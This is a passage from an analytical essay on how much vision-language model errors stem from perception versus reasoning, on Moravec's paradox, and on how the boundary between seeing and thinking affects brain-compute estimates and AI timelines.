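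Current models can solve abstract visual puzzles, but they still miscount and misjudge distances in pictures that give people no trouble. This fits the idea that perception limits them more than reasoning does on many visual tasks. But it doesn't show that better perception caused the rise in ARC scores, which could also have come from better reasoning about grids the models received as text.

### Which errors could better seeing or better reasoning fix?

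In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the replacement test to 17 benchmarks and four models with a method called Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA). They took 200 questions from each benchmark, found the ones a model got wrong, and tried to fix those errors in two ways.

To improve perception, a stronger model described the picture in detail without seeing the question. The original model then tried again, once from the description alone and once from the description and the picture together, and a correct answer either way counted as a fix. To improve reasoning, the original model described the picture without seeing the question, and the stronger model answered from that description. A correct answer counted as a fix only if the stronger model could also answer correctly from the picture itself. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna each served as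 the stronger model, and success with either was enough.

This gives two fractions for each combination of model and benchmark:

perceptual headroom = errors fixed by a better description / all errors

reasoning headroom = errors fixed by a better reasoner / all errors

The table shows some of the results as percentages, with perceptual headroom before the slash and reasoning headroom after it. PerceptionBench tests basic visual skills, MMMU contains expert-level questions from academic subjects, MME tests both perception and cognition, and MathVista consists of mathematical problems about charts and diagrams.

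| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench | 43 / 20 | 42 / 13 | 38 / 19 | 35 / 16 |
| MMMU | 41 / 64 | 46 / 57 | 51 / 52 | 47 / 54 |
| MME | 55 / 70 | 38 / 47 | 55 / 53 | 79 / 51 |
| MathVista | 24 / 9 | 15 / 6 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 9 |
| Average of all 17 | 46 / 43 | 43 / 36 | 45 / 33 | 48 / 36 |

Yang and colleagues call these quantities "recoverable headroom" because they describe what would help a particular model, and the same benchmark can give opposite results for different models. On MME, better reasoning would fix more of the Qwen models' errors than better perception would, but for Gemma, better perception would fix far more. On MathVista, better descriptions fixed more errors than better reasoning for all four models, even though the benchmark is supposed to test mathematical reasoning.

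The two fractions also overlap, so they don't divide the errors into failures of seeing and failures of reasoning. The overlap measures that Yang and colleagues report imply that about 40% of the errors fixable by at least one method were fixable by both. A stronger reasoner may be able to make up for a vague description, and a clearer description can make the reasoning easier. In such cases it makes little sense to ask which ability was missing. On MathVista, about three quarters or more of each model's errors were fixed by neither method.

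The comparison probably favours perception somewhat. With two stronger models and two ways of using each description, the original model had up to four chances to correct an error, while the reasoning test allowed only two and imposed an extra condition. Many of the questions are multiple-choice, so extra chances mean more lucky guesses. This may partly explain the small average differences in the table, but it is less likely to explain the large gap on PerceptionBench.

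Yang and colleagues also checked whether a model's own description is a fair substitute for the picture by comparing the model's accuracy when answering from each. The two scores were very closely related (R² = 0.97), and accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points lower on average with the description. So for these models and benchmarks, putting the picture into words lost little of the usable information.

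### Training the two abilities

Yang and colleagues also looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Reinforcement learning helped less on benchmarks where a model had more to gain from better perception, and more on those where better reasoning could fix a larger share of the recoverable errors.

In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Sudoku and graph colouring to study why models fail visual puzzles. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. They chose these tasks because each picture can be transcribed exactly, either as the digits in the grid or as a list of connections. They could therefore check whether a model had transcribed the picture correctly, and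 separately give it the correct transcription to test its reasoning.

They first trained two small models on worked examples. On Sudoku, Qwen3-VL-2B's reasoning accuracy rose by 43.6 points and its perception accuracy by 9.8. For InternVL3.5-2B, the gains were 44.8 and 0.2 points. Perception probably improved less because the transcription made up only about 2% of the text in each example, so training gave it little weight. Giving it more weight raised the share of problems the models solved from start to finish by up to 18.2 points.

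The same remedy failed with reinforcement learning, where the main problem seemed to be the reward. A model that reads a Sudoku correctly but then makes a mistake gets no reward for reading it correctly. When Wu, Lin and colleagues added a reward for correct transcription, scores rose by up to 6 points in three of the four combinations of model and task and fell by 1.6 points in the fourth.

Longer reasoning can make visual answers worse. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three models at various points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Some reasoning improved accuracy on all four benchmarks, but on the two with the most demanding pictures, accuracy fell more than 2% below its peak with further reasoning. They also used GPT-5 to classify the errors of one model, Vision-R1, and it attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic.

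In many of the perception errors, the model would have answered correctly if it had stopped sooner. Tian and colleagues put the share at 32% but also call it a majority. Both can be true if the 32% is a share of all errors and the majority is of perception errors alone. They call the measure loose because it counts a correct answer at any earlier point, even a lucky one.

They attribute the decline to "visual forgetting", in which the model paid less attention to the image tokens and more to its own text as its reasoning got longer. Showing it the picture again at intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning, which supports this explanation. In these cases the model had taken in the right information and then stopped using it, so calling the failure a "perception error" is debatable.

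Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, trained perception separately. They generated questions from detailed captions and used the replacement test to choose training data, keeping those questions that a model answered wrongly from the picture but correctly from the caption. They trained models first on these questions, then on text-based mathematics, and finally on problems that combine pictures with reasoning.

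This staged training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on visual mathematics from 45.2% to 51.1%. Training on the same material in a single mixture raised it to 49.6%. The model's reasoning was also 20.8% shorter with staged training than with the mixture. However, the staged version trained the vision encoder and the mixed version left it fixed, so the differences may not be due to the stages.

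The researchers also varied the order of the stages, which is a fairer test. Completely reversing the order lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 42.3% to 37.7%, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost only about one point. Swapping perception with text reasoning made little difference to either model. The results are therefore at least as good evidence for leaving the combined problems until last as for teaching perception first. Most perception errors also remained after staged training. An AI judge, which agreed with people in 33 of 40 checks, counted 781 of them across 3,044 problems, down from 857.

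### Deciding what to describe

All these versions of the replacement test assume that describing a picture is part of seeing, but a useful description already takes some judgement, because it leaves out almost everything and keeps what matters. Brooks made this point about the room with the bananas. Someone describing the child by the pond might mention the red coat, the ducks or the distance to the water, and if they choose the distance, they have probably already noticed the danger.

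Wang, Huang and colleagues kept each puzzle's rule out of the descriptions, but they told the models to look for the kinds of things people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, which are exactly what the rules are about. A list of every square's colour would be just as accurate, but the model would still have to work out which squares form an object. Most psychologists clearly count grouping squares into objects as seeing. The instructions also told the models that objects matter, and knowing that in advance is harder to classify as seeing or reasoning.

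PARA reduces the problem by hiding the question and asking for every visible detail, but the description can't exceed 1,024 tokens, so the model has to choose what to include. A stronger model may also be better at predicting what someone would want to know about a diagram. If it reports where two curves cross in an economics chart, the weaker model no longer has to infer that the crossing is the important point. PARA would count the resulting correct answer as a gain from better perception.

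*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts this dependence on the question and builds it into the training of a model. The model is given the question and alternates between reasoning and writing down what it finds in the picture. A second model, which isn't given the picture, then tries to answer from those notes alone. If it answers correctly, the first model gets a reward for perception. People who judged whether the notes were sufficient agreed with this test in 86% of 979 cases.

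The reward works well as a training method. Without it, the model's score on a test of finding small details fell from 86.6 to 79.7, while its scores on reasoning tests hardly changed. But the reward doesn't show where perception ends and reasoning begins. Wang, Xu and colleagues give "the slope is positive" as an example of a fact the notes might contain, and a model could go further and write a conclusion in them. The second model would then answer correctly, and the first would be rewarded for perception even though it had done some of the reasoning.

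Wang, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that some pictures, such as mazes, are hard to put into words. If a model fails to solve a maze from a written description, the cause may be the description rather than the model's vision or reasoning.

The problem is smallest for tasks like Sudoku, where everyone agrees on the correct transcription. Wu, Lin and colleagues used artificial tasks because a correct transcription is hard to define for real pictures. For ordinary scenes, the replacement test can still show that a model would benefit from better descriptions, but where it divides seeing from reasoning depends on how much the describer included.

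Counting the description as perception also raises perception's share of the compute. Qwen3-VL-8B needs about 2.1 × 10¹³ FLOP to process a picture and write a 1,000-token description of it. If the model then reads the description without the picture and writes an answer of the same length, perception accounts for about 40% of the total. If only the vision encoder counts as perception, that share is less than 2%.

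## Does reasoning need less computation than seeing?

GPT-6 Astra is better than people at mathematical reasoning about pictures but worse at counting what is in them. Researchers found a similar imbalance in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to computers. Programs at the time could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely.

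People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributes it to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is poorly organised for it. A machine therefore needs much more computation to match the brain at seeing than at reasoning.

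Arithmetic is the extreme case. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after several years of work, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

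The robots' early failures, like Brooks's complaint about the bananas, are better evidence about programming than about compute, although Moravec also blamed slow computers. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he estimated that computers were then 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human senses.

Moravec's argument also depends on where he draws the line between seeing and thinking. He groups common sense and visual problem solving with perception, and he says people sense instinctively that a height is dangerous or an animal is a threat. Recognising a "child in danger" would probably belong in the same group. That leaves arithmetic, chess and formal proofs as the kind of reasoning that needs little computation, and they are only part of central intelligence.

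### What chess adds

By 1991, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players. They received the moves through a keyboard because robots at the time could not reliably find and move the pieces.

Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, ran at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The comparison does little to confirm that figure. Moravec's 1991 estimate was ten times lower, and by that estimate Deep Blue had nearly a third of the brain's computing power.

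Deep Blue is also weak evidence that reasoning needs little computation. Its 3 × 10¹² operations per second are 3,000 times what Moravec allowed for the retina and 300 times what EfficientNet-B2 uses. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes forty years of progress in computer chess partly to a handful of good ideas, but especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. Kasparov examined far fewer, so he must have used judgement to choose which ones to examine. If that judgement came from recognising patterns on the board, some of his chess was closer to seeing than to calculation.

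### Ten bits per second

Another argument that thinking needs little computation starts from how slowly people act. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An advanced typist produces two words, or about ten characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Someone who memorises a scrambled Rubik's Cube in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. Most of the other activities in the survey fall between 5 and 50 bits per second.

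The senses take in far more information than reasoning uses. One cone, a photoreceptor for colour and detail, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner brain", which works with the few bits that matter for what the person does next. If compute rose in proportion to the flow of information, the inner brain would need almost no compute.

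A small output can take an enormous amount of computation. Choosing one of about 30 legal chess moves produces at most 5 bits. In three minutes, a computer as fast as Deep Blue performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations to make that choice, or about 10¹⁴ per bit. Mathematicians may need a century to determine whether a conjecture is true, and the answer is a single bit.

Vision can have a small output too. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely labels produces about 10 bits, so EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁸ FLOP per bit. A language model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token needs 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write each token. If a token is about four characters long and each character carries about one bit, the model uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per bit, or 200 times as much as the classifier. This comparison is crude, but it counts against the argument that thinking needs little computation because its output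 is slow.

Input rates are no better a guide to computation. According to *The restless brain*, about 10⁶ bits per second leave the retina and only 10⁴ reach the layer of V1 that receives them. Zheng and Meister allow up to 10⁸ for the optic nerve and think its signals reach V1 with little loss. V1 has around a billion neurons whichever figure is right.

Zheng and Meister find the prefrontal cortex harder to explain. It has about as many neurons as V1, but the decisions that researchers associate with it seem to need very few. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many findings from experiments in which macaques judge what they see, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing explanation for why the inner brain has billions of neurons.

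These neurons may do simple work inefficiently, in which case a machine could replace them with little compute, as Moravec's argument would predict. Zheng and Meister doubt this, because single neurons are quite precise and there is little evidence that the brain keeps many copies of the same one. They suspect that laboratory tasks are too simple to reveal what the prefrontal cortex does. Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, and the neurons might be needed to switch between such tasks. In that case, imitating the prefrontal cortex might take about as much compute as imitating V1. Zheng and Meister suggest that the region could contain thousands of small modules for different tasks, but they call this idea very speculative.

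The figure of 10 bits also leaves out much of what the brain does. It counts only choices that affect the outcome of a task, as Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. When someone turns one face of a Rubik's Cube, the choice of face counts, but the control of grip, muscles and joints does not. Jiang also leaves open whether the brain produces plans faster than people can act on them.

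### The running compute of a model that reasons

Language models allow a more direct test. Their running compute is approximately

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and in many large models they are a small fraction of the total. A model with 40 billion active parameters running at 50 tokens a second needs 2 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 50 = 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is 1/25 of a V100's top speed and 1/250 of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough to match the whole brain.

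Models of about this size can do difficult mathematics. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system built from NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra won a gold medal at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that SU-01, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, reached the gold standard on the 2025 problems.

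The table compares the compute for one stream of text with the compute for a steady stream of pictures.

| System | Activity | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | Labelling ten pictures a second | 10¹⁰ |
| SU-01 | Writing 50 tokens a second | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Writing 50 tokens a second | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Writing 50 tokens a second | 5.5 × 10¹² |
| ViT-H+ | Extracting general visual features from ten pictures a second | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
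| Qwen3-VL-8B | Processing ten pictures a second | 5 × 10¹³ |

Reasoning in a single stream at 50 tokens a second takes more compute than labelling ten pictures a second, but less than good general vision at the same picture rate. Qwen3-VL-8B, which does both reasoning and general vision, uses about 60 times as much compute for the pictures as for the tokens, or about 10 times as much if only its vision encoder counts as seeing.

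The speeds are somewhat arbitrary. At one picture a second, ViT-H+ would use less compute than Nemotron. Ten pictures a second is at least based on how fast people recognise things, but there is no comparable measure of how many tokens a second correspond to human thought. It would be fairer to compare the total computation needed to finish a task.

### The cost of a hard problem

The IMO sets six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. For each problem, Moshkov and colleagues' system started with 384 attempted proofs, written by three versions of Nemotron. Two of the versions then each judged every attempt eight times. If no proof passed all 16 judgements, the system revised the most promising ones and tried again, for up to eight rounds. It worked entirely in ordinary language, without a calculator or any other tool.

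Official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold. The FLOP figures in the table are token counts multiplied by 1.1 × 10¹¹, which is twice the number of Nemotron's active parameters. The last column shows how long a brain would take to do that much computation at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Problem | Points out of 7 | Tokens up to the submitted proof | FLOP | Time at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
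|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.57 million | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 7 | 227 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.9 hours |
| 3 | 1 | 106 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 hours |
| 4 | 7 | 20.4 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 minutes |
| 5 | 7 | 36.4 million | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 67 minutes |
| 6 | 1 | 312 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 9.5 hours |
| All six | 30 | 707 million | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 22 hours |

The system kept working after it found these proofs, and the full run came to 2.31 billion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At Carlsmith's figure, a brain would need 71 hours to do that much computation. A contestant has nine hours, so the system used about as much computation as eight contestants' brains do during the contest. The actual total is somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out the computation for reading the proofs and for relating each new token to the long text before it.

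By this measure, reasoning takes much more computation than seeing. ViT-H+ could process ten pictures a second for the nine hours with about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly what Nemotron used on the first problem. Nemotron used more computation on each of the other five problems than ViT-H+ would use to process pictures at that rate for a whole day.

Searching so widely may be wasteful. At 10 bits per second, a contestant who spends 90 minutes on a problem processes about 54,000 bits, or perhaps 13,500 tokens. Nemotron had produced about 400 times as many tokens before its first proof was ready. SU-01 suggests that a system can manage with less computation. One attempt of 100,000 tokens uses 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about as much as ViT-H+ uses for half a minute of vision. But SU-01's direct answers only reached bronze level, and it achieved gold by repeatedly checking and revising its proofs.

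Estimating the hardware requirement from these FLOP figures alone gives too low a number. The full run took 4,785 hours of processor time on NVIDIA GB200 chips, so each chip performed about 1.5 × 10¹³ useful FLOP per second on average. A V100 could reach more than six times that speed in 2020. Writing text one token at a time requires moving a lot of data between memory and processor, which Carlsmith assumes is not a limitation.

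### Mathematics in 2026, and robots

AI systems went well beyond contest problems in 2026. In September an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It proved that, under the standard equations of fluid motion, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed within a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 copies of a model, working at the same time, found the proof after 88 hours and 130 billion tokens. Each copy wrote about 41 tokens a second on average, close to the 50 assumed above. If the model had 40 billion active parameters, the work would have taken 10²² FLOP, at an average of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That rate is more than 30 times Carlsmith's figure for a brain, and the actual model may be much larger. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution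 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost of the compute in the millions of dollars.

Other discoveries needed far less computation. Nearly 100 copies of the same model settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. *GPT-Next Solves an 80-Year-Old Math Problem for Less Than $1,000* reports the cost of another OpenAI result, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart.

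In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). At ten tokens a line, writing it out once would take 170 million tokens, about a quarter of the number Nemotron used to produce its six IMO proofs.

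These results fit Moravec's paradox as he first described it, since the models that produced them belong to a generation that still miscounts eggs. But no person had solved these problems, so we can't use the compute they took to estimate how much a human-level reasoner needs. The results do show that some reasoning can use almost any amount of compute, because more copies of a model can explore more approaches.

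Robots have developed more slowly than Moravec expected. In 1991 he forecast that robots able to clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients would arrive between 2000 and 2010. He expected robots that learn from experience to follow, then robots that simulate a task before trying it, and finally, in the 2030s, robots that reason. Instead, computers could prove new theorems before household robots could do the work he expected of the first generation.

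He thought those first robots would need about a billion operations per second. In 2020, a single V100 was 100,000 times faster than that, yet there was still no such robot on the market. Either he greatly underestimated the compute, or something else was holding robots back, such as a lack of training data or of good mechanical hands. Perception is probably part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra is much worse than people at locating a described object in three dimensions, which a robot has to do before it can pick up a cup.

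### Training, and perception already done

Running compute excludes the computation needed to acquire an ability. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the parameters. Moshkov and colleagues produced one of their three versions of Nemotron by training the model further on up to 3.5 × 10¹⁰ tokens of worked proofs and checks. That comes to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 50 times as much as the entire contest run.

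The model's original training would have taken far more computation. Training a model of this size on ten trillion tokens, an assumed but realistic amount of text, would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 2 × 10²³ for the image classifier CoAtNet-7. Reasoning accounts for only part of the difference, since the same training also teaches a model languages and many facts.

An estimate of the compute needed to create a human-level system has to include training, but an estimate of the compute needed to run one can leave it out. Each person has to learn separately, while developers can train a model once and copy it. Moravec made this point in 1998, when he imagined factory computers 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside robots.

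The compute used to run a language model also leaves out the perception that people have already done for it. Nemotron received each IMO problem as typed text that stated every relevant fact and nothing irrelevant. Someone standing beside a pond has to pick out the relevant facts from what they see.

The small amount of compute a text model uses is therefore a fair estimate for reasoning about problems already put into words. A machine that has to extract the facts from images itself could easily use more compute on vision than on the reasoning that follows, as in the figures for Qwen3-VL-8B.

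### Thinking in pictures

Some human reasoning may be partly visual. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) compared calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool of older mental processes. He thought geometric proofs depended on the ability to see points, lines and symmetries, and that creative work relied more on the older processes than on explicit steps.

If he was right, reasoning needs little computation only when we leave out the older machinery it depends on. The visual cortex would still be active when a mathematician worked on a proof with closed eyes, so an estimate of the compute for human reasoning would have to include some of the compute for vision. His evolutionary argument would also be less useful for dividing the brain, because a recent ability that depends on old machinery has little tissue of its own.

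Competitors in memory contests, for example, often memorise long strings of digits by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving each item at a particular place along the way. Later they repeat the walk and "see" the items again. Zheng and Meister treat this as a trick for fitting an abstract task to a brain that evolved for navigation. A computer can store the same digits directly in a few hundred bytes.

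Machines can often replace imagery in geometry too. A program that Herbert Gelernter described in 1963 used coordinates and large searches to match the visual intuition of a fairly good human geometer. Nemotron reached the gold standard with words and symbols alone. Imagery may still help people find proofs, but a machine evidently doesn't need pictures to reason at this level. People born blind reason as well as anyone else, which also suggests that specifically visual imagery is optional.

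Imagery may be harder to do without in everyday situations. Moravec's third generation of robots would rehearse cooking a beef Stroganoff many times in a simulated kitchen, where a robot could bang its elbow on a cabinet and learn to use the other arm. He expected this to require another big increase in computing power, before the robots did any abstract reasoning. Likewise, a person who sees a child near a pond may picture the next few seconds instead of reasoning from facts about children and water. A machine that worked this way would spend most of its compute simulating the scene, and very little concluding that the child was in danger.

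## How far does the compute estimate move when the line moves?

Picturing the next few seconds beside the pond could count as vision or as thought, and anyone who scales up from vision has to decide which. The more of the brain they count as visual, the less they have to scale up. The effect on the estimate depends on the calculation, and sometimes it disappears once the other inputs change to match.

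### Widening and narrowing the visual region

ViT-H+, the general vision network, needs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. Suppose it would need ten times as much compute to match people at its tasks (g = 10), and that those tasks use a fifth of the visual cortex's capacity (s = 20%). Both values are near the middle of the defensible ranges. Matching the visual cortex would then take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁵ / v.

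The table changes only v, measured as a share of the brain's mass. It assumes a visual cortex of 5 billion densely packed neurons, with V1 making up three tenths of it. The last row uses Kording's figure of half the brain, which includes the neighbouring areas that represent meaning.

| What counts as visual | v | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| V1 only | 3.3% | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| The visual cortex | 11% | 9.1 × 10¹⁵ |
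| Half the brain | 50% | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |

The estimate changes 15-fold between the first row and the last. Uncertainty about the anatomy has a similar effect even if the line doesn't move, since Carlsmith's range of 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons changes the result tenfold.

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values, with v at 11%.

| Input | Range | Whole-brain FLOP/s | Change |
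|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fraction (v) | 3.3% to 50% | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ | 15-fold |
| Task share (s) | 10% to 50% | 4 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ | 5-fold |
| Gap factor (g) | 1 to 100 | 9 × 10¹⁴ to 9 × 10¹⁶ | 100-fold |

The gap factor matters most. It also varies 100-fold in Carlsmith's estimates from EfficientNet-B2. In those estimates, s varies about 33-fold because nobody knows how much of the visual cortex's work is labelling pictures.

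The 15-fold effect of v depends on keeping s at 20%, which is hard to justify when the region changes size. In the middle case, the network's tasks use 20% of 11% of the brain, or 2.2%. Suppose we extend "vision" to half the brain, and the added tissue does none of the network's tasks. The tasks still use 2.2% of the brain, which is 4.4% of the larger region. With s at 4.4% and v at 50%, the whole-brain estimate is still 9.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

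Narrowing the region to V1 calls for a different correction. A network that names objects also does work that the brain does in later areas, so only part of its compute should be compared with V1. If V1 does three tenths of the work, we should count three tenths of the compute, and the total again stays the same. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* matched an entire network to V1, which raised its estimate.

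So if we knew what share of the brain the network's tasks use, moving the line where vision ends wouldn't change the estimate. But nobody knows that share, and published estimates use separately chosen values of v and s, so the line does affect them. It can also affect g. If recognising a child in danger is one of the tasks, a network that can't do it is further from human performance, and g should be higher. If recognising danger is a separate job that the visual cortex also does, s should be lower. Making both adjustments counts the same missing ability twice.

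### Taking vision out of a total

Subtracting vision from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain leaves 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if vision accounts for 10% of the total and 5 × 10¹⁴ if it accounts for 50%. These results differ by a factor of 1.8, while Carlsmith's mechanistic range spans a factor of 10,000.

A tenfold reduction would require p to be at least 90%. If compute is proportional to mass, even removing the entire cortex, which makes up about 82% of the brain's mass and includes most of the tissue people use for thinking, would reduce the total by a factor of only 5.6.

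Some people manage with much less than a whole brain. Carlsmith cites a study of 71 patients who had one half of the cerebrum removed or disconnected (a hemispherectomy) because of severe seizures. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients with relevant results. But disease has usually already damaged the hemisphere involved, and losing half the brain would only halve the compute. Carlsmith expects that language processing and scientific reasoning may not need the whole brain, but he would be surprised if evolution had kept large parts that use a lot of energy and do nothing necessary.

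Changing p has a small effect only if the total comes from another source, such as a synapse count. If the total comes from scaling up vision, p enters the calculation twice. With the visual cortex fixed at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the non-visual remainder is 10¹⁵ × (1 − p) / p. The remainder is 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if p is 10% and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if p is 50%, a ninefold difference.

### When thinking and seeing need different amounts of compute

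So far, every part of the brain has needed the same compute for its size. Let r be the compute needed to imitate a given amount of non-visual tissue, divided by the compute for the same amount of visual tissue. If the visual part needs C and makes up a share p of the tissue, one unit of visual tissue needs C / p. The remaining 1 − p needs r times as much per unit, so:

total = C × [1 + r(1 − p) / p]

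The table gives the total as a multiple of the compute for vision.

| Visual share of the tissue (p) | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.2 | 33 | 324 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 10 | 91 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |

When p is 10%, the total is 48 times as large at the highest r as at the lowest. How much the line matters also depends on r. Moving p from 10% to 50% changes the total by a factor of 1.7 if r is 0.1 and 8 if r is 10. If thinking needs little compute, most of the total comes from vision, so the amount of other tissue hardly matters.

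The comparisons of reasoning and vision in AI systems show how much compute particular programs use for particular tasks, but they don't determine r because they don't show how much brain tissue each program replaces. r may also change when the line moves, because counting the areas that represent meaning as "vision" changes the average for both parts.

A low r also weakens the conclusion that subtracting vision saves little. Suppose vision takes up half the tissue and r is 0.1, roughly as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Vision then accounts for 91% of the compute, and a system without it would need only an eleventh of the total.

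*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* discusses an extreme version of this case. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence could probably run a mind equivalent to a human one on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Someone objected that the chip would be too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. That objection doesn't apply to a mind that works only with text. Byrnes instead doubts the suggestion because the chip's 16 megabytes of memory probably could not hold enough knowledge.

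### From factors to years

A 15-fold difference in compute sounds large, but its importance depends on how quickly compute becomes available. If the supply grows by a constant factor each year, the delay is:

years = log(change in the estimate) / log(yearly growth)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of an earlier forecast, gives two measured growth rates based on data from the research organisation Epoch. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year because spending rose, prices fell and runs got longer. Better algorithms also made each FLOP about three times as useful every year, so "effective compute" grew 10.7-fold a year. Falling prices alone increase compute more slowly. The first column of results below assumes that the price of a FLOP halves every two years.

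| Change in the estimate | Price halves every two years | Training compute grows 3.6-fold | Effective compute grows 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (subtraction, p from 10% to 50%) | 1.7 years | 0.5 years | 0.2 years |
| 15-fold (v from 3.3% to 50%) | 7.8 years | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 48-fold (r from 0.1 to 10, p at 10%) | 11.2 years | 3.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 100-fold (g from 1 to 100) | 13.3 years | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |

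The price column suits someone who wants to run a system on a fixed budget. The other two columns describe developers who increased their spending every year, which they can't do indefinitely. At the recent pace, even the most extreme disagreement about where vision ends would shift the date by only a year or two. If spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, the same disagreement would shift it by almost eight years.

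### How Cotra turned a brain estimate into a date

Estimates of running compute don't say when anyone could afford to train such a system. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to bridge that gap for Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For the approach she gave the most weight, Cotra used this formula:

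training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra set her central value for F at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the apparent shortcomings of AI designs in 2020. P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with P, and H is the length of each example in subjective seconds.

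To estimate P, Cotra assumed that a network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and that it runs between 0.1 and 10 times a second. A model with an F of 10¹⁶ would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

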